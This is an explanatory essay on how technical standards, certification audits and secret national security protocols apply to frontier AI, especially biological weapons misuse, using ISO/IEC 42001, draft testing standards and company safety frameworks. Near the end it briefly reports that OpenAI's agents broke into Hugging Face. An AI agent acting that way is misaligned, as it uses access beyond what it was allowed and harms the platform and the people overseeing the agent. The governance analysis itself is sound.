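# Technical standards and national security protocols for frontier AI: what they can and cannot deliver

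## What technical standards are and how they come to bind

Technical standards and national security protocols are two ways to limit the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A technical standard is a document, usually voluntary, that sets agreed requirements, methods or vocabulary for repeated use. A national security protocol is a procedure, often secret, that security agencies run or help to run to test a model, see it before the public does or protect it from theft. Supporters of each believe it can prevent the worst misuse of AI, especially its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

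The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common use. Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, but they note that other scholars also count the rules of business consortia and open-source communities as standards. The wider definition is useful for AI because much of the detailed technical work happens outside the recognised bodies.

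### Four kinds of standard

The simplest standards define terms. "A4", for example, means a specific size of paper, with sides in the ratio √2 to 1, so a paper mill and a printer manufacturer don't need to discuss it. *Standards at a glance*, a British guide for beginners from the AI Standards Hub, uses the same example. ISO/IEC 22989 similarly defines AI terms.

Other standards specify a method of measurement. For example, the protection factor on a bottle of sunscreen is useful because laboratories use the same procedure to measure it, though the procedure does not set how high the factor should be.

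A management system standard specifies how an organisation must run a process. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality management. A factory can meet it while making a product of modest quality, as long as it plans, checks and corrects its work as the standard requires. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to organisations that develop or use AI.

Finally, a performance requirement sets a level that the product itself must reach. Shipping containers must meet such requirements, and anyone with the right equipment can test whether a given container does.

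These kinds of standards depend on each other. A performance requirement is enforceable only with an agreed measurement, which in turn depends on shared terms. AI still has few measurement standards. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites the institute's finding that relatively few projects of the main ISO/IEC committee on AI have dealt with measurement, and that none covers the effects of deployed AI systems on society. Lane adds that there is no shared method for evaluating whether developing a standard does any good.

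Roberts and Ziosi see this as a difference between AI and older products. A container standard is detailed enough to build and test from, but a standard for advanced AI needs a further layer of technical specifications that define which test to run and how. Without that layer, a standard may call for testing a model for dangerous capabilities but leave the developer to choose the test.

### Who writes them

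The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) in ISO. Each country has one vote in the two organisations' joint committees. Their committee on AI, SC 42, had 45 participating countries and 25 observers when Roberts and Ziosi wrote. Firms have no vote, but they can take part by placing their experts in a national delegation or by working through a non-profit association with liaison status, which can comment on drafts.

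Regional bodies do similar work for groups of countries. CEN and CENELEC, for example, write European standards, some at the request of the European Commission. National bodies also write their own standards. Standards from professional societies and industry consortia spread because customers or partners ask for them. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes benchmarks for AI models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, publishes technical reports. Government AI safety institutes issue guidance that often serves the same purpose.

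The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that governments should refer to market-driven standards instead of writing technical requirements themselves. One would expect this position from a business lobby, but the paper also concedes that standards often grow out of the needs of developers and deployers rather than those of regulators. A government that cites such a standard avoids drafting its own requirements but accepts the priorities of developers and deployers.

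### From proposal to publication

The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* set out the rules of procedure. A new edition, the first common rulebook for both organisations, took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). "Participating members" in the table are the national bodies that have committed to working actively in the committee.

| Stage | Document | What lets the project move on |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | A formal proposal within 24 months |
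| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting say yes, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, name experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | The experts in a working group agree on a text |
| Committee | Committee draft | The chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | In a 12-week vote of all national bodies, two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
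| Approval | Final draft | A six-week vote with the same two thresholds |
| Publication | International Standard | |

The count excludes abstentions and votes against a draft submitted without technical reasons. The second threshold can be harder to meet. If only participating members voted and 70 per cent were in favour, the draft would meet the first threshold but fail the second, because 30 per cent would be against.

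The ISO/IEC Directives define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no major group with a stake in the matter keeps up "sustained opposition" on a point of substance. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but if that fails, it can record the objection and go on with the draft. The objector can appeal. A single country or group of firms therefore has no veto, though a determined minority can slow the work a good deal.

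Standards development is slow. ISO (2026) told its committees in a letter that every project must now reach the approval stage within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. Until this month, committees chose between tracks of different lengths, which Roberts and Ziosi give as 18, 24 and 36 months. The four rounds of voting and comment take 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting the time needed to draft the text and answer objections. A chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Even so, Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies like ISO should write about well-established practice and leave fast-moving test methods to consortia and AI safety institutes.

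Money also shapes the result. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* lists the organisation's 2024 income as 22.6 million Swiss francs in membership fees, 14.9 million in royalties from members that sell its standards and 7.0 million from its own sales. This income pays for the Geneva office, but whoever sends an expert bears the cost of that expert's travel and working hours. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that civil society organisations, small and medium-sized firms and countries of the Global South are short of both the money and the time for this. One interviewee thought that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedure. Another contrasted specialists paid by large technology companies, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts who struggle to find five.

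Some large companies also place experts in several national committees, which gets round the rule of one country, one vote. Yet several frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees, according to the same interviews. Their absence is a problem for anyone who wants a standard on catastrophic misuse, because these companies know most about what their models can do. The study examined fairness in language models, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons, but there is little reason to think the shortage of expertise would be less severe for weapons.

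### How a voluntary document gains force

Some standards need no enforcement. A railway that ignores the common gauge, for example, cannot run its trains on its neighbours' track. Roberts and Ziosi point out that AI safety standards mostly aim to limit harm to other people, and that a model works just as well for its owner if the owner ignores them. The pressure to comply therefore has to come from outside, through five main routes.

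- A law can cite the standard. Citation sometimes makes it compulsory; under the EU's AI Act, a firm that follows a harmonised European standard earns a presumption that it has met the law.
- A government or another large buyer can write the standard into its procurement terms, which shuts out suppliers who do not meet it.
- A company can put the standard into a contract with its supplier. Failure to meet the standard is then a breach of contract.
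- An insurer can demand conformity before it covers a firm, or charge less to firms that can show it.
- A court that hears a negligence claim can treat a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. Compliance does not guarantee that the firm will win, but a firm that ignored the standard will have some explaining to do.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions where a standard would not serve a legitimate policy aim.

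Law and customers seem to drive much of the everyday use of standards. In a survey of 861 standards users, which CEN-CENELEC reported in *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*, quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting a standard, while regulation and suppliers' requirements justified its day-to-day use. Small firms and European organisations dominated the sample, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Roberts and Ziosi heard that few organisations had adopted the international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. This is partly because general-purpose models have customers in every industry, and no single buyer has quite the power that a big retail chain has to make its suppliers get certified.

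### Certificates and the bodies behind them

A law or contract that refers to a standard is of little use if nobody can tell who meets it. Checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard is called conformity assessment. A firm may do the checking itself, but then the customer has only the firm's word. In certification, an independent body examines the firm and attests that it meets the standard. In accreditation, another body examines the certifier and confirms that it is competent. *Discerning Signal From Noise*, a Canadian report from SRI, gives the Standards Council of Canada as an example of an accrediting body.

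The result is a chain of trust. A buyer who has never visited the factory relies on the certificate because an accreditation body the buyer trusts has examined the certifier. SQS, a Swiss certifier accredited by the Swiss Accreditation Service, is in the middle of such a chain. According to its *Course of business 2025*, it earns most of its accredited turnover from ISO 9001 and two other management system standards, on the environment and on health and safety at work. The chain for AI is newer. ISO/IEC 42006, listed in OIML's *International Standards on AI*, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

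However competent the auditors at every level, a certificate shows only that the standard's requirements were met. If those requirements concern process, the certificate is not evidence about the product. AI products also keep changing. Some experts told Roberts and Ziosi they feared that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after issue, and thought that certifying the organisation might be better. An organisation changes more slowly than a model, but certifying it does not establish how dangerous its latest model is.

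### National security protocols

The World Trade Organization has six principles for developing international standards, and the first two are transparency and openness. Anyone can obtain a standard, though they may have to pay for it. A national security protocol departs from both principles, often deliberately. Security agencies may set its thresholds and choose its tests without publishing either, as with the classified benchmarking of cyber capabilities under US Executive Order 14409.

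There are good reasons for the secrecy. To test whether a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous, an evaluator needs questions with known correct answers, and publishing those would help an attacker. A developer who had seen the test could also, deliberately or not, train a model to pass it. Secrecy also helps protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. The rules for guarding the weights are less effective once a thief has read the rules in full.

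Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible, and a second laboratory cannot repeat the test. A foreign government has little reason to accept the result. No accreditation body vouches for the testers either, so trust in the result depends entirely on confidence in the agency.

### Misuse, uplift and four questions

CBRN misuse is the deliberate use of a model to obtain, make or deliver a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Much of the relevant science is in textbooks, so a model is not dangerous merely because it can discuss it. The risk is usually measured by uplift, which is the extra success a person gains at a task from using a model, compared with other available means. In a hypothetical trial, if 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with only an internet search, and 25 in 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 15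 percentage points. The uplift for trained virologists might be larger or close to zero, because they face different obstacles. A performance requirement for this risk would therefore have to state a level of uplift, how to measure it and what kind of person to test.

Four questions make it possible to compare instruments as unlike as a published management standard and a classified test:

1. What does it specify? It may be a term, a test, a process or a level that the model itself must reach.
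2. Who checks? The developer may do so alone, or a certifier, a customer or a government agency may do it.
3. Whom does it bind? Some instruments cover every developer above a certain size, others only those who sign up or who want to sell to a particular buyer.
4. What follows from failure? The answer can be a ban on release, a fine, a lost contract, a withdrawn certificate or nothing at all.

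## ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is the international management system standard for AI, and several large AI companies advertise certificates to it. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it, from a hospital with one diagnostic tool to the developer of a frontier model. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged.

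### Clauses, controls and the firm's own choices

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, use the same clause numbers, so a firm that already runs a management system under either standard can extend it to AI. Clause 4 deals with what the management system covers, and clause 5 with the duties of top management, which must issue an AI policy. Clause 6 covers planning for risk. Clause 7 requires competent staff and orderly documents, and clause 8 requires the firm to carry out what it planned. Clauses 9 and 10 require it to audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

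The firm chooses the scope. It has to consider the law and the requirements of customers and other affected parties, but there is no minimum scope, so a firm may include everything it does with AI or only a single product.

The firm also writes its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies its risks, estimates the likelihood of each and the harm it would do to the firm, individuals and society, and compares the results with the criteria. A separate impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The firm selects controls for risks that need treatment, and designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

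A control is any measure that changes a risk or keeps it where it is. Annex A lists 38 of them in nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data used for the system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess potential effects on society |
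| System life cycle | 9 | Define tests and the criteria for using them |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep use within the intended purposes |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between partners and suppliers |

A firm does not have to adopt every control in Annex A. It compares its own controls with the annex to check that it has not missed a necessary one, and records its choices and reasons in a "statement of applicability". It can also add controls that are not in the annex. Annex B gives advice on implementing each control, and a firm need not justify departing from that advice.

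ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on how to run the risk management process and analyse effects on the organisation, individuals and society. A firm can be certified without following that guidance, because the references to it are in notes and the bibliography. The only other document whose content counts as part of the requirements is ISO/IEC 22989, which sets out the vocabulary.

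### The audit cycle

The firm audits itself first, at intervals it sets. It must choose auditors who can be impartial, report the results to the relevant managers and have top management review the whole system. If the firm fails to meet a requirement (a "nonconformity"), it must correct the failure, look for the cause and check whether similar failures exist elsewhere.

The certifier's visits follow a different timetable, set by ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers. The first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the firm is ready for stage two. In stage two, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the firm does what its documents describe. A major nonconformity blocks the certificate until the firm corrects it. The certificate then lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and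 a full audit before renewal.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for organizations that certify AI management systems, mainly on what the audit team must know about AI and how much time it should spend on the audit. These requirements should exclude auditors with no knowledge of AI. However, auditors who meet them may still not know virology, which an audit of biological risk also requires.

### Which developers hold certificates

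Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. The audit predates ISO/IEC 42006, so Schellman must have worked from the general rules and whatever the accreditation board had added. Anthropic's announcement names no models or products, so customers have to consult the certificate in the company's online trust centre for the exact scope.

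Schellman also certified IBM's management of its Granite language models. IBM reported that the process took less than three months and that the auditors found no nonconformities.

Microsoft's certificate covers two products, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. One of them, Azure AI Foundry Models, is a service that includes OpenAI's models. The certificate concerns how Microsoft manages the service and presumably does not cover how OpenAI trained and tested the models.

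Whether OpenAI is certified is less clear. CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists it as a certificate holder, along with Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. OpenAI's security page states that the company "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its consumer and business products and models. The same page uses the word "certifications" for information security and privacy but not for AI management. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, and its *Trust Portal* does not include the standard in the company's list of ISO certificates. Those pages may be out of date, but a firm can also follow the standard without hiring a certifier, and OpenAI's wording is equally consistent with that.

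Meta and xAI are not on CEPA's list, though the list is not an official register. CEPA thinks the certificates are valuable to nervous corporate customers because they show that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI. But it concedes that they do not guarantee that Anthropic's Claude "cannot be misused".

### A worked example: biological misuse

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that can provide considerable information about virology, and applies for certification. The auditor would follow roughly these steps.

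1. The auditor reads the documented scope. It covers the public assistant and the programming interface, so an unreleased model that only employees use is outside the audit.
2. The auditor asks for the risk criteria. The developer has decided not to release any model that raises novices' success at a set laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. The auditor can confirm that the criterion exists and separates acceptable from unacceptable risk, but has no basis in the standard for demanding 5 points instead.
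3. The auditor looks for foreseeable misuse in the impact assessment. Annex B mentions national security, elections and access to loans, but not biological weapons. An auditor could still object if the developer of this model had left them out, since such misuse is easy to foresee.
4. The auditor examines how the developer measured the risk. The process must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", and there must be evidence that the staff are competent. The file contains a trial with an uplift of 4 points. Had the developer used a multiple-choice quiz, the auditor might have doubted that it measured laboratory success, but ISO/IEC 42001 names no test that would settle the argument.
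5. The auditor goes through the controls. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and has built filters to catch the rest. Neither measure is in Annex A, so the developer has added both to its statement of applicability. The auditor checks that they are in operation and that the right managers accepted the remaining risk.
6. The auditor picks a recent release and asks for its file. The test plan, the results and the approval should all be older than the launch. The auditor does not repeat the trial.
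7. The auditor reads the logs and incident reports since that launch. If a filter was off for a week, there should be a record that someone noticed, repaired it and found the cause.

If everything is in order, the developer gets a certificate. The certificate is accurate, since the developer has a management system that meets the requirements and uses it.

A second developer, with a limit of 40 points and a measured uplift of 30, would pass the same audit. If the first developer then broke its own rule by releasing a model that measured 12 points, the auditor would record a nonconformity against it but not against the second developer, whose model gives novices far more help. The first developer could have avoided the finding by raising its limit to 15 points before the launch, provided that it documented the change and its managers approved. When a model fails the developer's own criteria,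 Annex B advises the firm to reconsider or manage the deficiencies, but does not forbid release.

The audit is still useful. When a launch is close and the biological trial is late, somebody in the company will want to skip the trial, which is harder if the auditor will notice the missing record at the next visit. A regulator or court can also ask for the files after an accident. But the standard binds only firms that adopt it, or whose customers or governments insist on it, and the certifier can do no more than withdraw the certificate, which doesn't stop a firm from selling the model.

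### Closer to the model: SC 42's work on testing

ISO/IEC 42119-8, now in preparation, might help the auditor at step 4. It deals with the quality of systems that generate text in reply to text prompts, and ISO counts safety as part of that quality. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses where experts do not yet agree enough for a full International Standard. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It also covers interpreting and documenting results. MLCommons, which is contributing to the drafting, sees the central question as what makes a benchmark useful.

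Singapore has promoted the project. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore presented the draft at SC 42's plenary meeting in April, which more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies attended. A companion document, ISO/IEC 42119-7, gives guidance on red teaming for any type of AI system.

ISO/IEC 42119-8 is at an early stage. The vote on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). In June 2026, ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory stage. The working group had produced a draft, but the full committee had not yet reviewed it.

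The same committee, SC 42, has a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, which means it has not yet committed to writing a standard on the subject. James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, leads the work item and also edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026).

An auditor could use ISO/IEC 42119-8 to ask whether the developer had built its biological test properly. The standard's published scope does not include a level of danger at which a model should stay off the market, so the developer would still choose that limit. The title also suggests that the standard covers a narrow range of systems, those that respond to text with text. An AI agent that operates other software for hours, or a model that designs proteins, does much more than that.

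### Drafting time and the life of a test

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. At its release in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, gives both figures in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Flawed problems may have lowered the first score. But the correction affected 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath as a whole, so even if every flawed problem had been unsolvable, the early models must have failed most of the sound ones too.

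The test lasted 14 months. In about the same time, ISO/IEC 42119-8 went from an approved proposal to a working draft. If ISO counts its new 36-month limit from mid-2025, the project could take until mid-2028 to reach the approval stage. A mathematics test differs from a weapons test, and a laboratory trial with human novices is harder to saturate than a list of questions. Still, a particular benchmark written into an ISO standard is likely to be out of date on publication.

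ISO has faster routes, such as letting an outside body write its own specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this is enough, because even the fast procedures are slow compared with AI development, and the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the result in their own interests. Their interviewees also said that openness slowed the work, because new participants, who could not always attend regularly, reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

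Roberts and Ziosi propose that ISO write process standards, which adapt more easily to new technology. ISO/IEC 42001 supports their point. It names no benchmark or model and requires a new risk assessment whenever significant changes are proposed or occur, so a developer can replace a saturated test without waiting for a new edition. The European standards bodies were willing to adopt the 2023 text in 2026, as iTeh's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) shows for the Slovenian edition.

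ISO/IEC 42001 ages slowly because it specifies no test and sets no limit, but without these a reader can't learn anything about danger from the certificate. A standard on how to construct a good test, such as ISO/IEC 42119-8, is a reasonable compromise, because the principles of good testing change more slowly than the questions in a test.

### The proposal for machine-readable protocols

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes attaching the missing information to the model itself. Each AI system would carry a "risk manifest", which the paper compares to a nutrition label. This structured file, which software could read, check and compare, would identify the model and its developer, describe its purpose and limits, and show which legal requirements it falls under in each country. Every regulator would read the same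 file but apply its own thresholds.

Wasi and colleagues' main precedent is European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation set the obligations, and ISO/IEC 27001 gave companies a practical way to meet many of them. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, since ISO/IEC 27001 governs how a company works while a manifest has to describe how a model behaves, and the same model may behave differently when given new prompts. They also do not measure how much ISO/IEC 27001 improved compliance. A closer parallel is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. It spread after a US executive order and government purchasing rules made it a condition of sale, and they hope manifests will spread the same way.

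Wasi and colleagues answer the objection that standards lag behind innovation by proposing a modular format. A body such as ISO would issue major versions every few years, and smaller extensions for particular fields could come out faster. This would work for the format, since a new data field takes little time to define, but people must still agree on the test whose result goes into it.

A cryptographic signature can prove that nobody altered a result after signing, but not that the developer ran an honest test. Under the proposal, independent auditors would therefore repeat evaluations on the same data, and a certificate could be revoked if the model's behaviour in use departed from the certified values. This is a stronger check than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which doesn't require anyone to run the model.

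The manifest, however, does not require any measurement of biological misuse risk. Its three core measures are bias, energy use and the origin of the data. Concerns about misuse and dual-use knowledge, which serves both medicine and weapons, appear only in a summary under ethical considerations. A later version could add a field for uplift, but auditors would then need the test material to repeat the evaluation, and biological test material may be too dangerous to give to every certifier who asks.

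## The proposed American standard for frontier AI risks

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each firm set its own limit on risk, and the international committee behind it has only a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models. An American committee has gone further by starting a standard specifically on the dangers of frontier AI. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers and represents the country in ISO, announced the project, INCITS 594202x, in June 2026. The project draws much of its material from policies that AI companies wrote for themselves.

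### Scope, membership and stage

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, is in charge of the standard. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the standard will be a framework covering every stage of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems. The announcement lists advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of the risks. The standard's title limits it to risks "unique" to frontier AI, so existing standards will presumably still cover familiar problems such as biased hiring software.

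The standard would be voluntary, and ANSI's announcement does not specify who would check conformity or what would happen to a developer that fell short.

Any organisation or individual can join the work by signing an agreement and paying the fees, according to INCITS's *Where IT all begins*, and a small firm has the same vote as a corporation or a government agency. Equal votes would do little to stop companies from outvoting charities if far more companies joined. ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, the rulebook for all accredited developers, therefore also calls for a balance of interests. Each voting member belongs to a category, such as producers or users. On a safety standard, no category should normally have more than a third of the members, and on any other standard no category should have a majority. In a committee of 30, AI developers could hold ten seats under the stricter rule and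 15 under the looser one. A standard on biological and cyber threats ought to count as a safety standard, but it could also be considered a management standard for the IT industry, and the announcement does not settle the question.

The rule's effect depends on how the committee draws the categories. ANSI's *Standards Action* (2026), a weekly bulletin of new projects and drafts, shows how widely they vary. A project on electrical cables has three categories (producers, users and general interest), while one on industrial saws has eleven, including insurance, labour and testing laboratories. Microsoft develops AI models and also sells access to OpenAI's, so it might be classed as a producer or as something else. If cloud providers and corporate customers count as separate interests from developers, companies with much the same commercial aims could hold most of the seats without breaking the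 rule.

Outsiders can also comment. They have 30 days to respond to the notice of a new project in ANSI's bulletin, which later invites public comments on the draft. Other accredited developers have similar duties. NIST (2025), for example, commits in its procedures to giving notice early enough for everyone directly affected to take part in the debate.

The project is at an early stage. The "202x" in its number is a placeholder for the publication year. ANSI was still recruiting people to write the framework in mid-June. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), the draft programme of a conference held in Denver on 29 July, refers to a "newly approved framework", but this probably means approval of the project, since a committee could hardly have written and approved the text in six weeks. ANSI's later report on the conference doesn't mention a draft.

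### The company frameworks

According to the conference programme, the new framework draws on the risk management processes that leading developers have published. These are their frontier safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and governments and companies endorsed the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum lists twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

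A typical framework works in four steps:

1. The developer sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which extra measures apply. An example would be the ability to give a novice substantial help with a known biological weapon.
2. It evaluates the model to see whether it has reached the threshold, often with a quick test first and a longer one if the quick test gives cause for concern.
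3. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards that the framework links to it, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security for its weights.
4. Senior managers decide whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether to release the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for a given type of risk, "high" and the more severe "critical". An internal Safety Advisory Group helps manage the risks, and a board committee provides oversight. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the higher threshold in cybersecurity, but it restricted the release rather than withholding the model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and the release to selected customers began two days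 later.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to set safeguards for each of its "AI Safety Levels", which the company modelled loosely on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether certain measures were sufficient. Anthropic also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

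A company can therefore withdraw a promise in its own framework when keeping it becomes expensive, but it could not change a consensus standard by itself. It could stop following the standard, but a certifier, or a customer whose contract cited the standard, would then have grounds to object.

The revision also complicates the committee's work. If the committee bases the standard on what most developers now do, the standard may not include a duty to pause, because the company best known for promising to pause has dropped that promise. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

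### How the frameworks compare with ISO's risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford University, compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with four international standards. The researchers chose these five frameworks because they were among the most established. The standards were ISO 31000 (risk management in general), ISO/IEC 23894 (its application to AI), ISO/IEC Guide 51 (safety in standards) and ISO 14971 (risk management for medical devices). The researchers compared the texts stage by stage but could not see what the companies did internally, so a company may follow practices that its framework omits.

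| Stage | What the ISO standards call for | What the 2025 frameworks mostly contain |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Criteria that take account of consequences and likelihood | Capability thresholds, usually described as scenarios |
| Identifying risks | A search for known and new risks | A fixed list, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks |
| Analysing risks | Several techniques, ending in an estimate of the risk | Mainly tests of the model, with some study of how attackers might use it |
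| Evaluating risks | A comparison with the criteria, before and after safeguards | A comparison with the threshold, less often repeated after safeguards |
| Treating risks | A justified plan and a check on the remaining risk | Specific safeguards, with little on how the company will apply them |

Both sides make named people responsible, involve senior management, provide for later revisions, and compare findings with criteria set in advance.

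In some respects the frameworks go further than the ISO standards. Anthropic's and Microsoft's used an early, less thorough assessment to decide when a model needed a deeper one, a step that general risk standards rarely include. Google's called for giving the model extra tools during tests, so that the results would reflect what users could later build with it. Several frameworks provided for outside testing or for reporting serious incidents, and neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers such reports. A committee that simply applied the ISO standards to frontier AI would lose these practices.

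The largest gap is in the thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely explained why they had set a threshold at a particular level, or how likely and how severe the harm would be once a model reached it. Civil aviation is much more explicit. It requires that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of constant operation for one aircraft. An engineer can use this figure to work out how reliable each part must be. A scenario in which a model "substantially helps" a novice gives no comparable target. It also doesn't show whether the top level for biological weapons is as dangerous as the top level for cyberattacks.

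Companies also differ over what they compare the model with. OpenAI's framework used "marginal risk", which is the risk a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft's seemed to do the same. The choice of baseline can decide whether a model may be released. Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed at a laboratory task without AI, and a developer may release any model that raises the success rate by no more than 5 points above what the best model on the market already allows. Six releases in a row, each adding 4 points, would all be allowed and would take the success rate to 34 per cent. If the baseline were always the novice without AI, the second release would exceed the limit. A standard could remove the ambiguity by fixing the baseline, or at least by making each developer state its own.

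### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on addressing safety in standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The choice of definition affects what a developer has to weigh.

A company whose new model may help novices make a pathogen would assess the risk differently under ISO 31000 and Guide 51. Under ISO 31000, it would consider its own objectives, which might include public safety but also revenue and keeping up with competitors. It would therefore count a delayed launch as a risk too, and would consider good outcomes as well as bad ones. Buying insurance would be a legitimate way to treat the risk, although it would protect only the company. Under Guide 51, the company would look at harm to people, which insurance would not reduce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*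 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to Guide 51 for this reason, and does not count transferring or accepting risk as mitigation because neither reduces harm.

Anthropic's revised policy on pauses illustrates the difference. A competitor's progress affects a company's objectives, so it fits easily into an ISO 31000 analysis. Under Guide 51, the company would also have to argue, for instance, that a pause would cause more harm by letting a less careful developer take the lead. That may be true, but it is a claim about harm that others could examine and dispute.

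Guide 51 also has a serious difficulty, because it requires an estimate of the probability of harm. Aviation regulators can count failures over millions of flights, but there is no such record for attacks with weapons made with the help of AI. The probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, which no test of a model can measure.

The risk depends heavily on how many people try to make a biological weapon, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose ten people a year try, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. One attack would succeed about every 100 years. If a model raises each person's chance to 1 in 200, one would succeed about every 20 years. If only one person a year tries, the model shortens the interval from about 1,000 years to 200. A laboratory trial might help analysts estimate the change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, but not the number of people who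 try, so two honest analysts with the same trial results could disagree about the risk by a factor of ten.

ISO 31000 is easier to apply here because it treats uncertainty as part of the risk and allows qualitative criteria. But this also lets a company describe almost any decision as consistent with its criteria. Under Guide 51, the company would at least have to state which probability it had assumed.

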